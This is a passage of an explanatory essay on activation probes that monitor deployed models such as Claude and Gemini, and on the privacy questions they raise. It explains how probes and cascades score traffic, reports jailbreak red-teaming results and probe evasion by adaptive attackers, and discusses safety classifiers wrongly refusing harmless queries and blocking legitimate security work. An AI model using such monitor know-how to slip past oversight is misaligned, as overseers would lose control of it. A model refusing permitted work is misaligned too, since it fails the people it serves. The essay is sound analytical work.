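# Monitoring the internal states of deployed AI models: safety, privacy and surveillance

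## How a monitor reads a model's internal states, and who is involved

Activation monitoring means running small detectors on the numbers that a language model computes while it handles a conversation. AI companies use it to catch misuse, such as requests for help with weapons or with breaking into computers, and to catch misbehaviour by the model itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind the detectors that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini, its main model. Anthropic runs similar detectors on Claude traffic. The detectors need so little computing power that a company can apply them to every exchange. This raises a privacy problem, because they also run when people who aren't misusing the model tell it about their health, debts or marriages.

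A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token. These lists are the model's activations, or internal states. Llama-3.3-70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download, has 80 layers and computes 8,192 numbers per token at each one, so a message of 1,000 tokens produces about 655 million numbers. The model uses them to work out the next token and then normally discards them. Patterns in these numbers track what the text is about, and a detector can learn to pick out one such pattern, although a person would learn nothing from reading the raw numbers.

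### From numbers to a score

A detector of this kind is called a probe. The simplest version, the linear probe, is one line of arithmetic:

s = σ(w·h + b)

The letter h stands for the list of activations, w for a list of weights, one per activation, and b for the bias, a single number that shifts every score up or down. The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total, w·h + b, into the score s, which lies between 0 and 1.

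In a toy model with three activations instead of 8,192, an exchange produces h = (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe has w = (1, 0.5, 2) and b = −3. The products are 2, −0.5 and 1, which add up to 2.5. Adding the bias gives −0.5, and σ(−0.5) is about 0.38.

The monitor flags an exchange when its score is above a set threshold. It would flag this exchange, which scored 0.38, at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted sum of missed attacks and false positives (harmless exchanges that the probe flags), with the most weight on false positives in benign traffic. A company more worried about missing one attack than about bothering thousands of programmers could keep the same probe, lower the threshold and flag far more people.

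The weights and the bias come from labelled examples. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study from Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) used about 70,000 prompts written by Claude models, half of them attempts to extract instructions for biological weapons and half harmless. The researchers ran the prompts through the model they wanted to monitor, collected the activations, and adjusted w and b until the scores matched the labels as closely as possible. The usual penalty for a mismatch is cross-entropy, which is −ln(s) for a harmful example with score s and −ln(1 − s) for a harmless one. The penalty for the toy exchange above would be 0.97 if it were labelled "harmful" and 0.47 if it were labelled "harmless". Training on it as a harmful example would raise its score, because a higher score lowers the penalty. This training doesn't change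 the language model itself. To detect a different property, a developer needs little more than a new set of labelled examples.

Real exchanges run to thousands of tokens, each with its own activations, and the probe has to combine them into one score. A simple average gives a 50-token request in a 10,000-token document only half a percent of the weight. Cunningham and colleagues instead scored every token, kept a running average in which the newest token counts for half, and took the highest value that this average reached. At Google, probes that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them to pick out the highest-scoring stretches. Even the new designs did little against attackers who keep adapting their prompts to the defence.

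### Reading activations or reading text

The alternative to a probe is a text monitor, a second language model that reads the conversation and is asked whether, for example, the user is planning a cyberattack. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, compared the two approaches on one of OpenAI's models. A text monitor needs only an instruction and no labelled examples, but it has to process the conversation again. A probe needs labelled examples, often many, but adds very little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. A probe also requires access to the running model, whereas anyone with a transcript can run a text monitor.

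Cunningham and colleagues estimate that screening Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the normal running cost. Their linear probes added almost no cost and did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the monitored model's size, but the researchers did not test the probes against attackers trying to beat them.

A text monitor can also give a human reviewer a one-sentence reason for a flag, whereas a probe produces a number. Researchers can colour each word by how much it contributed to that number, which at least shows where the score came from. But a reviewer who receives only "0.93" has little choice except to read the conversation, so the less explanation a flag comes with, the more private text someone has to read to check it.

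The evidence is mixed on whether probes catch things that never show up in a model's text. Tillman and Mossing found that probes could clearly beat simply asking the model, given enough training data. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) tested probes on pairs of computer functions, one with a security hole and one with the hole repaired. On types of weakness absent from the training data, the probes gave the faulty version the higher score in 61 to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Their lead over the best prompting method was narrow and not always statistically significant. For factual errors, *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that the model's confidence in its own output worked at least as well as a probe as a warning sign in every model above 410 million parameters. The probe's remaining advantage was that it can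 raise a flag before the model writes anything. So far, the case for probes rests mostly on cost and speed.

### The high-stakes experiment

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, tested how well probes that need little compute can detect "high-stakes" interactions, which are those that might lead to significant harm, such as a medical emergency or a crime. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write about 8,000 training messages in English, French, German and Hindi, in matched pairs of high and low stakes. They trained the probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six different collections of text, including medical dialogues, statements about mental health and prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour.

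The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly picked high-stakes exchange scores above a randomly picked low-stakes one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The probe averaged 0.916. Llama-3.3-70B itself, reading the text and answering a question about it, reached 0.929. The probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, against roughly 16 billion for a text monitor with 8 billion parameters. The claim of a millionfold reduction in computation comes from this comparison, and it holds only if the monitored model is running anyway.

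AUROC overstates how well a detector will work on real traffic. At the threshold where 1% of low-stakes exchanges were flagged, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best text monitor caught 55%. Half the exchanges in the test collections were also high-stakes, a larger share than in any real stream of conversations. If 100 exchanges in 100,000 were high-stakes, the probe would flag 43 of them along with 999 low-stakes ones. Its precision (the share of flags that are correct) would be about 4%.

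McKenzie and colleagues accept that a probe this weak is not enough on its own when a flag directly affects the user. They propose a cascade, in which the probe screens everything and passes doubtful cases to a monitor that is more expensive to run, and they regard false-positive rates of 20 to 40% as reasonable for the first stage. Kramár and colleagues found that such a cascade made fewer errors than its language model did alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much to run. To an engineer, a false alarm at the first stage only wastes some computing. But McKenzie and colleagues list human review as an option for the second stage, and the person who wrote the message may mind if an employee reads it.

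The probe mistakenly marked a question about fetching a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its classification once the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also miss prompts advocating "responsible money laundering". On the mental health texts, the probes did worse than nearly every text monitor, and the researchers do not know why. This is a problem because many companies would like to detect distressed users. GPT-4o also supplied the labels for both training and testing. The researchers checked samples by hand and found good agreement, but the probe still learned GPT-4o's standard for what counts as high-stakes.

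### Who can run a probe

The developer trains the model and usually holds its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A cloud host, which may be a different company, owns the machines the model runs on. The operator, such as a bank with a chatbot, offers the model to its own customers or staff. EU law calls the operator the deployer. The end user writes to the model. A third party is anyone else who gains access to the exchange or to signals drawn from it. The state can be involved as a customer, a regulator or a police force.

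Only those who control a model's software while it runs can run a probe. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret, so customers just send text in and get text back. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run a copy.

| Party | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes, on its own servers | Only on copies it runs itself |
| Cloud host | Possible where it runs the model; contracts and security design may prevent it | Yes, where it runs the model as a service |
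| Operator | No, unless the developer or host offers it | Yes, if it runs the model itself |
| End user | No | Yes, on a private copy |
| Third party | Only through the developer or host | On its own copy |
| State | Only through the developer or host | On its own copy |

Cloud services complicate the distinction between developer and host. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that AWS owns, and the developer has no access to those accounts, the logs or customers' prompts. A developer could in principle ship a probe with its model and never learn what the probe found. For certain models, however, AWS requires customers to accept a setting that allows it to keep their data and share it with the developer, according to its *Data retention* page.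 AWS may also run its own automated checks, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* page, but these are not known to involve activations.

When a model's weights are open, the main barrier to reading its internal states is money, and the amount needed is small. McKenzie and colleagues rented cloud machines and spent about $7,000 on computing for the whole project, including failed experiments. Storing their datasets and saved activations, about 414 gigabytes, cost less than $10 a month.

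The researchers obtained activations by running existing test texts through Llama. Anyone with a transcript and an open-weight model can do the same, long after the conversation ended and whichever model took part in it. This produces the open-weight model's activations rather than the original model's, but the difference may matter little for a question like "is this person asking about weapons?" Deleting activations therefore protects the user much less if somebody keeps the text.

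### Four questions and a theory of privacy

Monitoring systems that look alike from outside can affect people very differently, depending on what the monitor reads (activations, text or both), who runs it, what information leaves it (a score, a flag or the whole conversation), who receives that information, and what can then happen to the person. In the high-stakes experiment, researchers ran a probe on activations and reported the scores in a paper, but took no action against anyone. Google runs a probe on the activations that a user's prompt produces, and a score above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure in place of the normal answer.

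Judging whether a given set of answers respects privacy requires an account of what privacy is. Scholars of law and computing most often use contextual integrity, which Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, brought into legal scholarship in 2004. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum 2019) defines privacy as the flow of information about people according to the legitimate norms of the setting in which they shared it. Describing a flow requires naming the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the condition attached, such as consent or confidentiality. For example, a doctor who learns of a patient's drinking problem can tell a specialist treating the same patient without violating the patient's privacy, but telling the patient's employer would break the norms of medicine.

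Nissenbaum's theory fits activations badly. She concedes that its norms don't cover raw signals such as mouse clicks at all, because they have no meaning in themselves, and a list of 8,192 numbers seems similar. The list gains meaning when a probe turns it into "seeks weapons help" or "high-stakes", so the flow to judge is the one that starts with the probe's output. Her five terms also leave out what the recipient does with the information. A colleague has pressed her to add use as a sixth, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. Asking what can happen to the person fills the same gap.

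*The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (Diamantis, 2025) argues that contextual integrity is too indeterminate to serve as a legal rule and that in court it would favour the better-funded side, usually the company. To apply the theory to a new technology, people look for an older setting that resembles it, as scholars did when they compared search engines to public libraries. A chatbot resembles a library, a doctor's office, a diary and a workplace tool, and a company's lawyers will pick the comparison that suits them.

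## Anthropic's probes on Claude traffic

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the monitor that stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The monitor is a cascade that starts with a probe on every exchange and can end in a refusal. The numbers below come from the January 2026 preprint. The version presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists fewer authors and has the same headline figures in its abstract.

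The "constitution" in the name is a set of written rules about what Claude may help with. Anthropic uses these rules to generate artificial exchanges, then trains its classifiers on those exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the class that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly.

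The first version, from 2025, used two text classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. They cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

Judging prompts and answers separately was a weakness, because some answers look harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt while Claude is still writing. Testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. The researchers then tried a cascade of two text models, a small one for all traffic and a larger one for the tenth that looked suspicious.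 Together with newer models and faster software, the cascade cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The small model accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it had to read every conversation, whereas a probe does the same screening at almost no cost.

### From a probe score to a refusal

The probe in the final system reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had tested the design on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. A probe that read all of the model's layers missed roughly 1.4% of the attacks, and probes that read fewer layers missed more. Reading every layer takes more computation than reading one, but the researchers estimate that it takes only about 377,000 operations per token on a mid-sized open-weight model.

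For each token, the probe computes the raw total z = w·h + b. A single odd token can have a very high total, and one flag cuts off the rest of the answer, so a monitor that reacted to single tokens would stop many innocent answers. In training, the researchers average the totals over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens each have a total of −3 and a sixteenth has a total of 10, their average is −2.19, which gives a score of about 0.10. The sixteenth token alone would score σ(10), which is above 0.99. Sixteen consecutive tokens that each have a total of 2 would average 2 and score 0.88. On live traffic, the researchers use a running average instead because it requires storing only one number between tokens, rather than the last 16.

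The training labels cause a harder problem. Each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to produce a score at every token, before the exchange is over. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless chemistry question, after which only one turns to weapons. If every token counted equally, training would push the score towards 0.5 throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give more weight to the tokens that the probe already scores highly:

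L = Σ aₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

L is the total penalty for the exchange, y is its label, and ℓ is the cross-entropy penalty. The sum over s runs over all the tokens, so the weights aₜ add up to 1. (The full formula also has a temperature setting, which the researchers set to 1.)

If an exchange has only three tokens, with smoothed totals of −3, −1 and 2, their weights are 0.006, 0.047 and 0.947, so the last token gets almost all the weight.

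| Label of the exchange | Penalty if all tokens count equally | Penalty with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| Harmless | 0.83 | 2.03 |

If the exchange is harmful, the low score at the opening and the high score at the end are appropriate, and the weighted penalty is small. If it is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the weights more than double the penalty. In the researchers' tests, smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and combining them reduced it most.

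When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic has trained to read the text for weapons content. The final decision uses both:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe's total is 1, the probe alone would give a score of 0.73. If the text classifier's total is −2, the combined total is −0.35 and the score falls to 0.41. If the final score is still too high, Claude refuses or stops partway through its answer.

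The researchers kept the probe in the second stage because it makes different mistakes from the text classifier. On the recorded jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Adding the probe to the small text classifier also improved detection more than adding a second text classifier did. Anthropic compares the activations to Claude's "gut intuitions" and says they are much harder for attackers to manipulate than the final output. The comparison of scores suggests only that the two detectors tend to miss different things.

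This monitor therefore reads activations first and, for a small share of traffic, the text as well. Anthropic runs both stages, and the consequence Cunningham and colleagues describe is a refusal. They don't discuss whether an employee sees the exchange. If nobody does, the remaining privacy question is whether machines alone can invade someone's privacy by reading it, which is disputed.

### What the published figures measure

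Cunningham and colleagues ran the complete system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refused 0.05% of queries. The second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges the probe escalated.

Cunningham and colleagues give 0.05% as the refusal rate for all queries, including harmful ones, whereas Anthropic presents the same figure as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". Cunningham and colleagues also call the trial a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a monitor scores live traffic without acting on it, so some or all of these refusals may have been hypothetical.

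Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop in refusals, measured against the original 2025 system's rate of 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of that older design refused only 0.073% of live queries, and their cascade of two text models refused 0.036%, compared with 0.05% for the system with the probe. The rates come from different periods and some of the systems guarded different models, so the difference between the last two may mean little. Even so, the rates are not evidence that the probe reduced refusals.

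The probe clearly reduced the computation needed for monitoring. The final system adds about one-eighth as much computation as the two-model cascade and one-fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would be higher for a model that takes less computation to run, because the second-stage classifier uses the same amount whichever model it monitors.

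Anthropic also offered outside testers up to $35,000 to break the system. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious hole, a method that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of any system they tested, but one hole is weak evidence for a ranking. At the two-model cascade's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 holes on average, and testers would find one or none about half the time. The trial supports the view that the cheaper system is about as strong as the more expensive one. Attackers can still evade probes, whether the probes are used alone or in a cascade.

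### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has disclosed less about live traffic. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "informed" the deployment of Gemini's misuse probes, and they thank a separate Google team for adding probes to the product. They do not say what share of traffic the probes cover, what share of live conversations they flag, or what a user sees when a probe flags a prompt. The probes in their study read only the user's prompt, so they can act before Gemini starts to answer but can't react to what it then writes.

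The test results include error rates for honest work that resembles an attack. Specialists collected harmless security questions, such as requests to explain a famous breach or to check code for weaknesses. The probe the researchers chose for further experiments flagged 6.7% of these, compared with 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts. It also flagged 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, flagged 14.1% of the security questions and 19.7% of the longer conversations.

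The gap is partly deliberate. When setting their threshold, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security question. They write that occasionally flagging harmless security questions is acceptable. This makes sense when most of a product's users have nothing to do with security, but it puts most of the burden of false alarms on the few who do.

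### Nine correct refusals in 5,000

The published refusal rates leave out how many refusals were justified. That depends mainly on how many users are really looking for help with weapons. Suppose that there are 10 million exchanges, that 10 of them are truly harmful, and that the monitor catches 9. Only the refusal rate in this example comes from Anthropic's trial. At 0.05%, the monitor refuses 5,000 exchanges, of which 4,991 are harmless:

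precision = 9 / 5,000 = 0.18%

Written generally, with p for the share of exchanges that are harmful, r for the share of those that the monitor catches, and f for the share of harmless exchanges that it wrongly flags:

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

When only one exchange in a million is harmful, catching more of the harmful ones hardly improves precision. A monitor that caught all 10 harmful exchanges and still refused 5,000 in total would have a precision of 0.2%. If 1,000 exchanges were harmful and the monitor caught 900, precision would be 18% with the same 5,000 refusals. For half the refusals to be correct in the original example, the monitor could wrongly refuse only 9 of the 10 million exchanges, about 550 times fewer than it does now.

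A precision of 0.2% can be tolerable for automatic refusals. About 555 people are wrongly refused for each harmful request that the monitor stops, but most of them can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. The refusal itself doesn't reveal the conversation to anyone else. Someone with 20 exchanges a day would be wrongly refused about once every 100 days. Many people would accept these wrong refusals if one of the nine harmful requests might have led to a chemical weapon attack.

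Some users are more likely than others to have harmless requests refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, so a toxicologist could be refused every week even if most users never are.

If Anthropic sent all 5,000 cases to the police, 4,991 innocent people would come under suspicion. A useful report has to identify the person and include at least part of the conversation. It may lead to an interview or a search, which an apology can't undo. The police would also have to work through about 555 false leads for each real case, so they might well miss some of the nine real cases.

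Employees could check the flags first, but that would also intrude on users' privacy. At five minutes per conversation, they would spend about 417 hours reading 5,000 private conversations to find the nine that were correctly flagged. A company therefore needs far stronger evidence to report a user than to refuse an answer, so it can't reuse the refusal threshold for reports. Neither the Anthropic nor the Google paper describes police reports based on probe scores.

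### From weapons to hacking

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, it announced "six new cybersecurity probes" to track different forms of misuse. SC Media, a computer security trade publication, reported that the probes monitor the model's activations while it generates a response, and Fortune (2026) also wrote that they monitor Claude's internal activity.

Anthropic used the probes because Opus 4.6 had become good at finding security flaws. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that the model found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software in tests before its release. It also scored close to 100% on Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, when it had 30 tries at each. The model's *System Card* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's existing cyber tests can no longer track progress. It also mentions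 past misuse, including extortion by criminals and an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributes to a state.

Anthropic extended its monitoring to hacking on its own judgement. It acknowledges in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, contains thresholds for weapons but none for cyber risks.

Critics of monitoring worry about function creep, the use of a monitoring system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. This is a mild case, since Anthropic built separate probes, announced them publicly and gave a plausible reason. But it also shows how easily monitoring can expand. The model already produced the activations, the new probes needed little extra computation, and no rule required the company to show that the model had crossed a threshold. Extending the monitoring further, to fraud or political extremism for example,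 would be just as easy.

Hacking is also much harder to police than weapons. Few people have an honest reason to want instructions for a nerve agent, but penetration testers break into computers for a living, with the owners' permission, to find weak points before criminals do. Analysts have to take malware apart to protect networks against it. Their requests can use the same words as an attacker's, and the difference lies in who is asking and what permission they have.

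Anthropic warned in the system card that it might start blocking traffic in real time and that this "may create friction for legitimate research and some types of defensive work". This had happened by October, judging by *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic's help page for security professionals. There, Anthropic acknowledges that its safety classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation (checking whether someone could really use a flaw), and invites professionals whose work "is being blocked" to apply for an exemption.

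All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which does the blocking, and neither document gives the number of researchers affected or the share of blocks that were mistakes. The October page refers only to "classifiers", which may read activations, text or both, so it is unclear whether the cyber probes cause these interruptions.

### Less blocking in return for identity and data

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is meant to keep its safeguards from blocking legitimate cybersecurity defenders. Approved users get fewer blocks on the company's most capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Everyone else can still use Claude's general models to review code, fix known flaws and search their own software for new ones.

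The October 2026 version replaced a single level of access with three: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. (A red team attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses.) An applicant has to pass an identity check, describe its security work and confirm it has the required security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days.

Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters can apply as individuals, but they need a paid plan and can get only the Defense tier. Users in that tier have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the passwords programs use to connect to Claude. Someone who stole such an account would face no more blocking than its owner does.

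Approval covers work on the organisation's own code and systems. A security firm that wants to use its access on a customer's systems has to apply again for each service. Anthropic isn't yet accepting applications for products that customers would operate themselves, such as a vulnerability scanner.

The program normally requires customers to let Anthropic retain their data, so that the company can look for misuse by the people it has approved. It also requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Customers who access Claude through one of Google's cloud services must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

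Approved users thus avoid much of the blocking, but Anthropic still monitors them more closely. A malware analyst with approval is less likely to lose an answer to an automatic block, but Anthropic knows who is asking, keeps the conversation and may have an employee read it. This can be a serious drawback for a security professional, because the conversation may describe an unpatched vulnerability in an employer's systems.

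Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for the Claude Fable or Claude Mythos models can also use the program under zero data retention, which means that nobody stores their prompts and outputs after processing. On Amazon's Bedrock service, which doesn't yet support human review of flags, only organisations with an exemption can take part. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which eligible organisations will keep the data in cloud storage that they control. The page lists these terms only for organisations, so an independent researcher gets the lowest tier of access and the weakest privacy.

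Anthropic says it may turn away an organisation whose main business is not defence against attacks, or whose identity and activities it cannot confirm. It also considers the laws under which the organisation operates, the risk that someone diverts the model's capabilities, and the risk that someone, such as a government, could compel access. Higher tiers have stricter requirements.

Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers because, it says, the capabilities are more likely to be passed on or repurposed. It does not ban these organisations, and the word "primarily" means the extra caution need not apply to a security firm with one police force among many clients.

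The US government also has a role in choosing who gets access. For the Specialized tier, Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth "in collaboration with the US government", although members of Project Glasswing, an earlier access scheme, keep their approval for current models. Anthropic doesn't explain on the page what officials learn about applicants or whether they can veto one. Consulting the government while being wary of firms that work for the police makes sense if Anthropic's main worry is that dangerous capabilities will spread, but it is harder to defend if the worry is that states will gain too much power over these tools.

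### One company deciding whom to trust

There is a statistical argument for exemptions, because an identity check supplies information that a probe doesn't get from the prompt. Kramár and colleagues' chosen probe caught about 91% of short attack prompts and wrongly flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions. If 1 in 100 security requests from the general public were malicious, about 12% of the requests flagged at those rates would be malicious. If only 1 in 10,000 were malicious among organisations whose identity and work had been checked, the figure would be about 0.14%. Blocking the checked organisations' flagged requests would therefore stop very few attackers and hold up many defenders.

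The argument depends on the checks being good. A criminal who passes them, or steals an approved account, gets a more helpful model than before. This is Anthropic's reason for retaining data and reviewing flags inside the program, and it's reasonable, because a company that has agreed to block less needs some other way to notice abuse.

The objection is that a private company decides who counts as a legitimate security researcher. Anthropic writes the criteria, judges the applications, and can narrow or withdraw a grant later. Its page describes no appeal process. Independent researchers can't reach the upper tiers, however skilled they are. Anthropic may reject a firm because of its country's laws, regardless of the firm's own conduct. Researchers may also need Anthropic's permission to use Claude to examine Anthropic's own software.

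The rules on customer work also matter commercially, because they give Anthropic a say in which security firms can build services on its strongest models, and Anthropic could one day want to sell similar services itself.

Anthropic could reply that somebody has to decide who gets access, since neither a probe nor a text classifier can reliably tell a defender from an attacker, and that opening the model to everyone would also be a decision that harms people. That is a good argument for vetting applicants, but a weaker one for letting the company do it without outside review, especially when a rejection can affect someone's livelihood. Anthropic's list of grounds for rejection helps, because applicants can see what counts against them. An independent appeal would help more, as would figures on how many applicants the company rejects and on which grounds.

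In practice, the objection matters more when Claude is clearly better at security work than the models available elsewhere, because a rejected researcher is then at a real disadvantage. As open-weight models catch up, exclusion harms researchers less, but it also protects the public less, because a rejected applicant, honest or not, can run such a model on a private machine, where Anthropic has no probe.

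## Does it invade privacy if only a machine reads?

The system that guards Claude against weapons requests can screen an exchange and refuse it without any employee seeing it. Lawyers and engineers have long disagreed about whether people lose privacy in such cases, which have involved wiretaps, email, photo libraries and private messages. A useful test of their arguments is the least intrusive monitor imaginable, a probe that runs on all of a chatbot's traffic, keeps neither text nor activations, and returns one score that only software uses. If the score is above the threshold, the chatbot refuses to answer, and nothing else happens.

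### The neighbour and the cat

Richard Posner, then a judge on a US federal appeals court, gave the best-known defence of machine reading in the Washington Post in December 2005. Days earlier, the New York Times had revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) was eavesdropping on Americans without warrants. Posner wrote that computers first sift the intercepted data for names, addresses and phone numbers that might matter to intelligence officers. He argued that this sifting cannot invade privacy because "a computer is not a sentient being". He also argued that it protects privacy by keeping most of the data away from human readers.

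The claim about protection holds only where people would otherwise do the reading. A probe protects privacy when it replaces employees who sample conversations, but not when a company adds it where nobody was reading before. The claim about sentience, if it is right, applies in both cases.

The philosophers Eldon Soifer and David Elliott offer a reason to think that reading by a machine may not invade privacy. In a passage quoted on the personal blog emptysqua.re, they imagine someone in the shower who notices an observer at the window, and point out that it matters a great deal whether this is the neighbour or the neighbour's cat. People want some control over how others judge them, and being seen by a cat doesn't threaten that. A linear probe is much more like the cat, because it only multiplies and adds numbers.

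The blog raises the worry that a language model is closer to the neighbour, and quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who argues that people react to human-seeming machines as though a person were present. That may well be true of chatbots, but users have already chosen to talk to the chatbot, and the probe doesn't add another human-seeming presence to the conversation.

US military intelligence worked for decades under a rule that resembles Posner's view. Under a Department of Defense manual (1982), information about Americans counted as "collected" only once an employee had received it for official use and taken some affirmative step. People often shorten this to "once an analyst reads it", which is slightly too simple. A staff handbook, extracts of which were published by The Intercept (2014), warned employees not to be misled by the ordinary meaning of the word. Collection triggered the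 manual's protections, so an agency could hold a great deal of data before they applied.

In March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. He said no, and within months Edward Snowden's leaks showed that it did. Clapper later compared the data to a library and said that, to him, "collecting" meant taking a book off the shelf and reading it.

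The Defense Department dropped the old definition of collection in a new manual in 2016. Information now counts as collected when an intelligence component receives it, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, and the rules on retention and deletion apply from then on. The Department of Defense (2016) attributed the new manual partly to changes in information technology since 1982.

The old rule was dangerous because somebody could read the stored data later. A new government might want it, or an employee might use it to look up a former girlfriend. A probe that stores nothing avoids this risk, as long as nobody else keeps the transcript.

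### The dog and the car

An Illinois state trooper stopped Roy Caballes for speeding. While the trooper wrote a warning, another trooper walked a drug-detection dog around the car, and the dog reacted at the trunk. The troopers found marijuana there, and a court sentenced Caballes to 12 years in prison.

In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that a police dog's sniff for drugs did not violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the state. The majority reasoned that a well-trained dog reveals only whether contraband is present, and that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing contraband. Four years earlier, the court had ruled against police who aimed a thermal imager at a house to detect heat from marijuana lamps, because the imager could also reveal lawful activity, such as when somebody was taking a bath.

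The case binds the police rather than AI companies, but its reasoning applies better than Posner's to a probe that stores nothing. That reasoning depends on how little the detector reveals, whether or not it is sentient. A probe that responded only to people building nerve agents would be much like the dog.

Real probes are less selective. Unlike possessing contraband, asking about nerve agents can be lawful, as it is when students, novelists and toxicologists do it. The "high-stakes" probe that McKenzie and colleagues built gives high scores to both medical emergencies and crimes, so it is more like the thermal imager. Returning only a score doesn't solve this, because a score for "pregnant" or "about to leave her husband" can reveal the whole secret.

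Justice David Souter, who dissented, attacked the assumption that dogs are reliable. He cited tests in which they gave false alarms between 12.5% and 60% of the time. Suppose that 1 car in 100 carries drugs, that a dog detects 90% of those, and that it wrongly reacts to 12.5% of the others:

precision = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.125) ≈ 6.8%

At these rates, about 93 of every 100 alerts would lead officers to search the luggage of someone with no drugs. Anthropic's monitor gives far fewer false alarms per exchange than such a dog gives per car, but its precision could still be much lower because it screens everybody. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the other dissenter, warned that the ruling would let police take dogs along rows of parked cars, or around cars waiting at a red light, with no suspicion of anyone. A probe on all traffic screens every user in this way, but if it stores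 nothing, a false alert denies an innocent person an answer, whereas a dog's alert leads to a search.

In *Automation and the Fourth Amendment* (2011), the law professor Matthew Tokson starts from a premise much like Posner's, that people lose privacy only to human observers. He argues that someone whose data has passed only through machines therefore still has privacy, which the Fourth Amendment should protect from the police. American courts have often held that people who give information to a company lose constitutional protection for it, and in 1979 the Supreme Court saw no relevant difference between a human telephone operator and an automatic switch. On Tokson's view the difference matters, so a company that defends its probe by saying that no person looks has given its users a good argument against handing their chats to the police without a warrant.

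### Consequences without a reader

When Google launched Gmail in April 2004, its software scanned the text of messages to choose which advertisements to show beside them. Thirty-one privacy and civil liberties groups asked the company to suspend the service. Google replied that no person read the mail and that spam filters also scanned messages.

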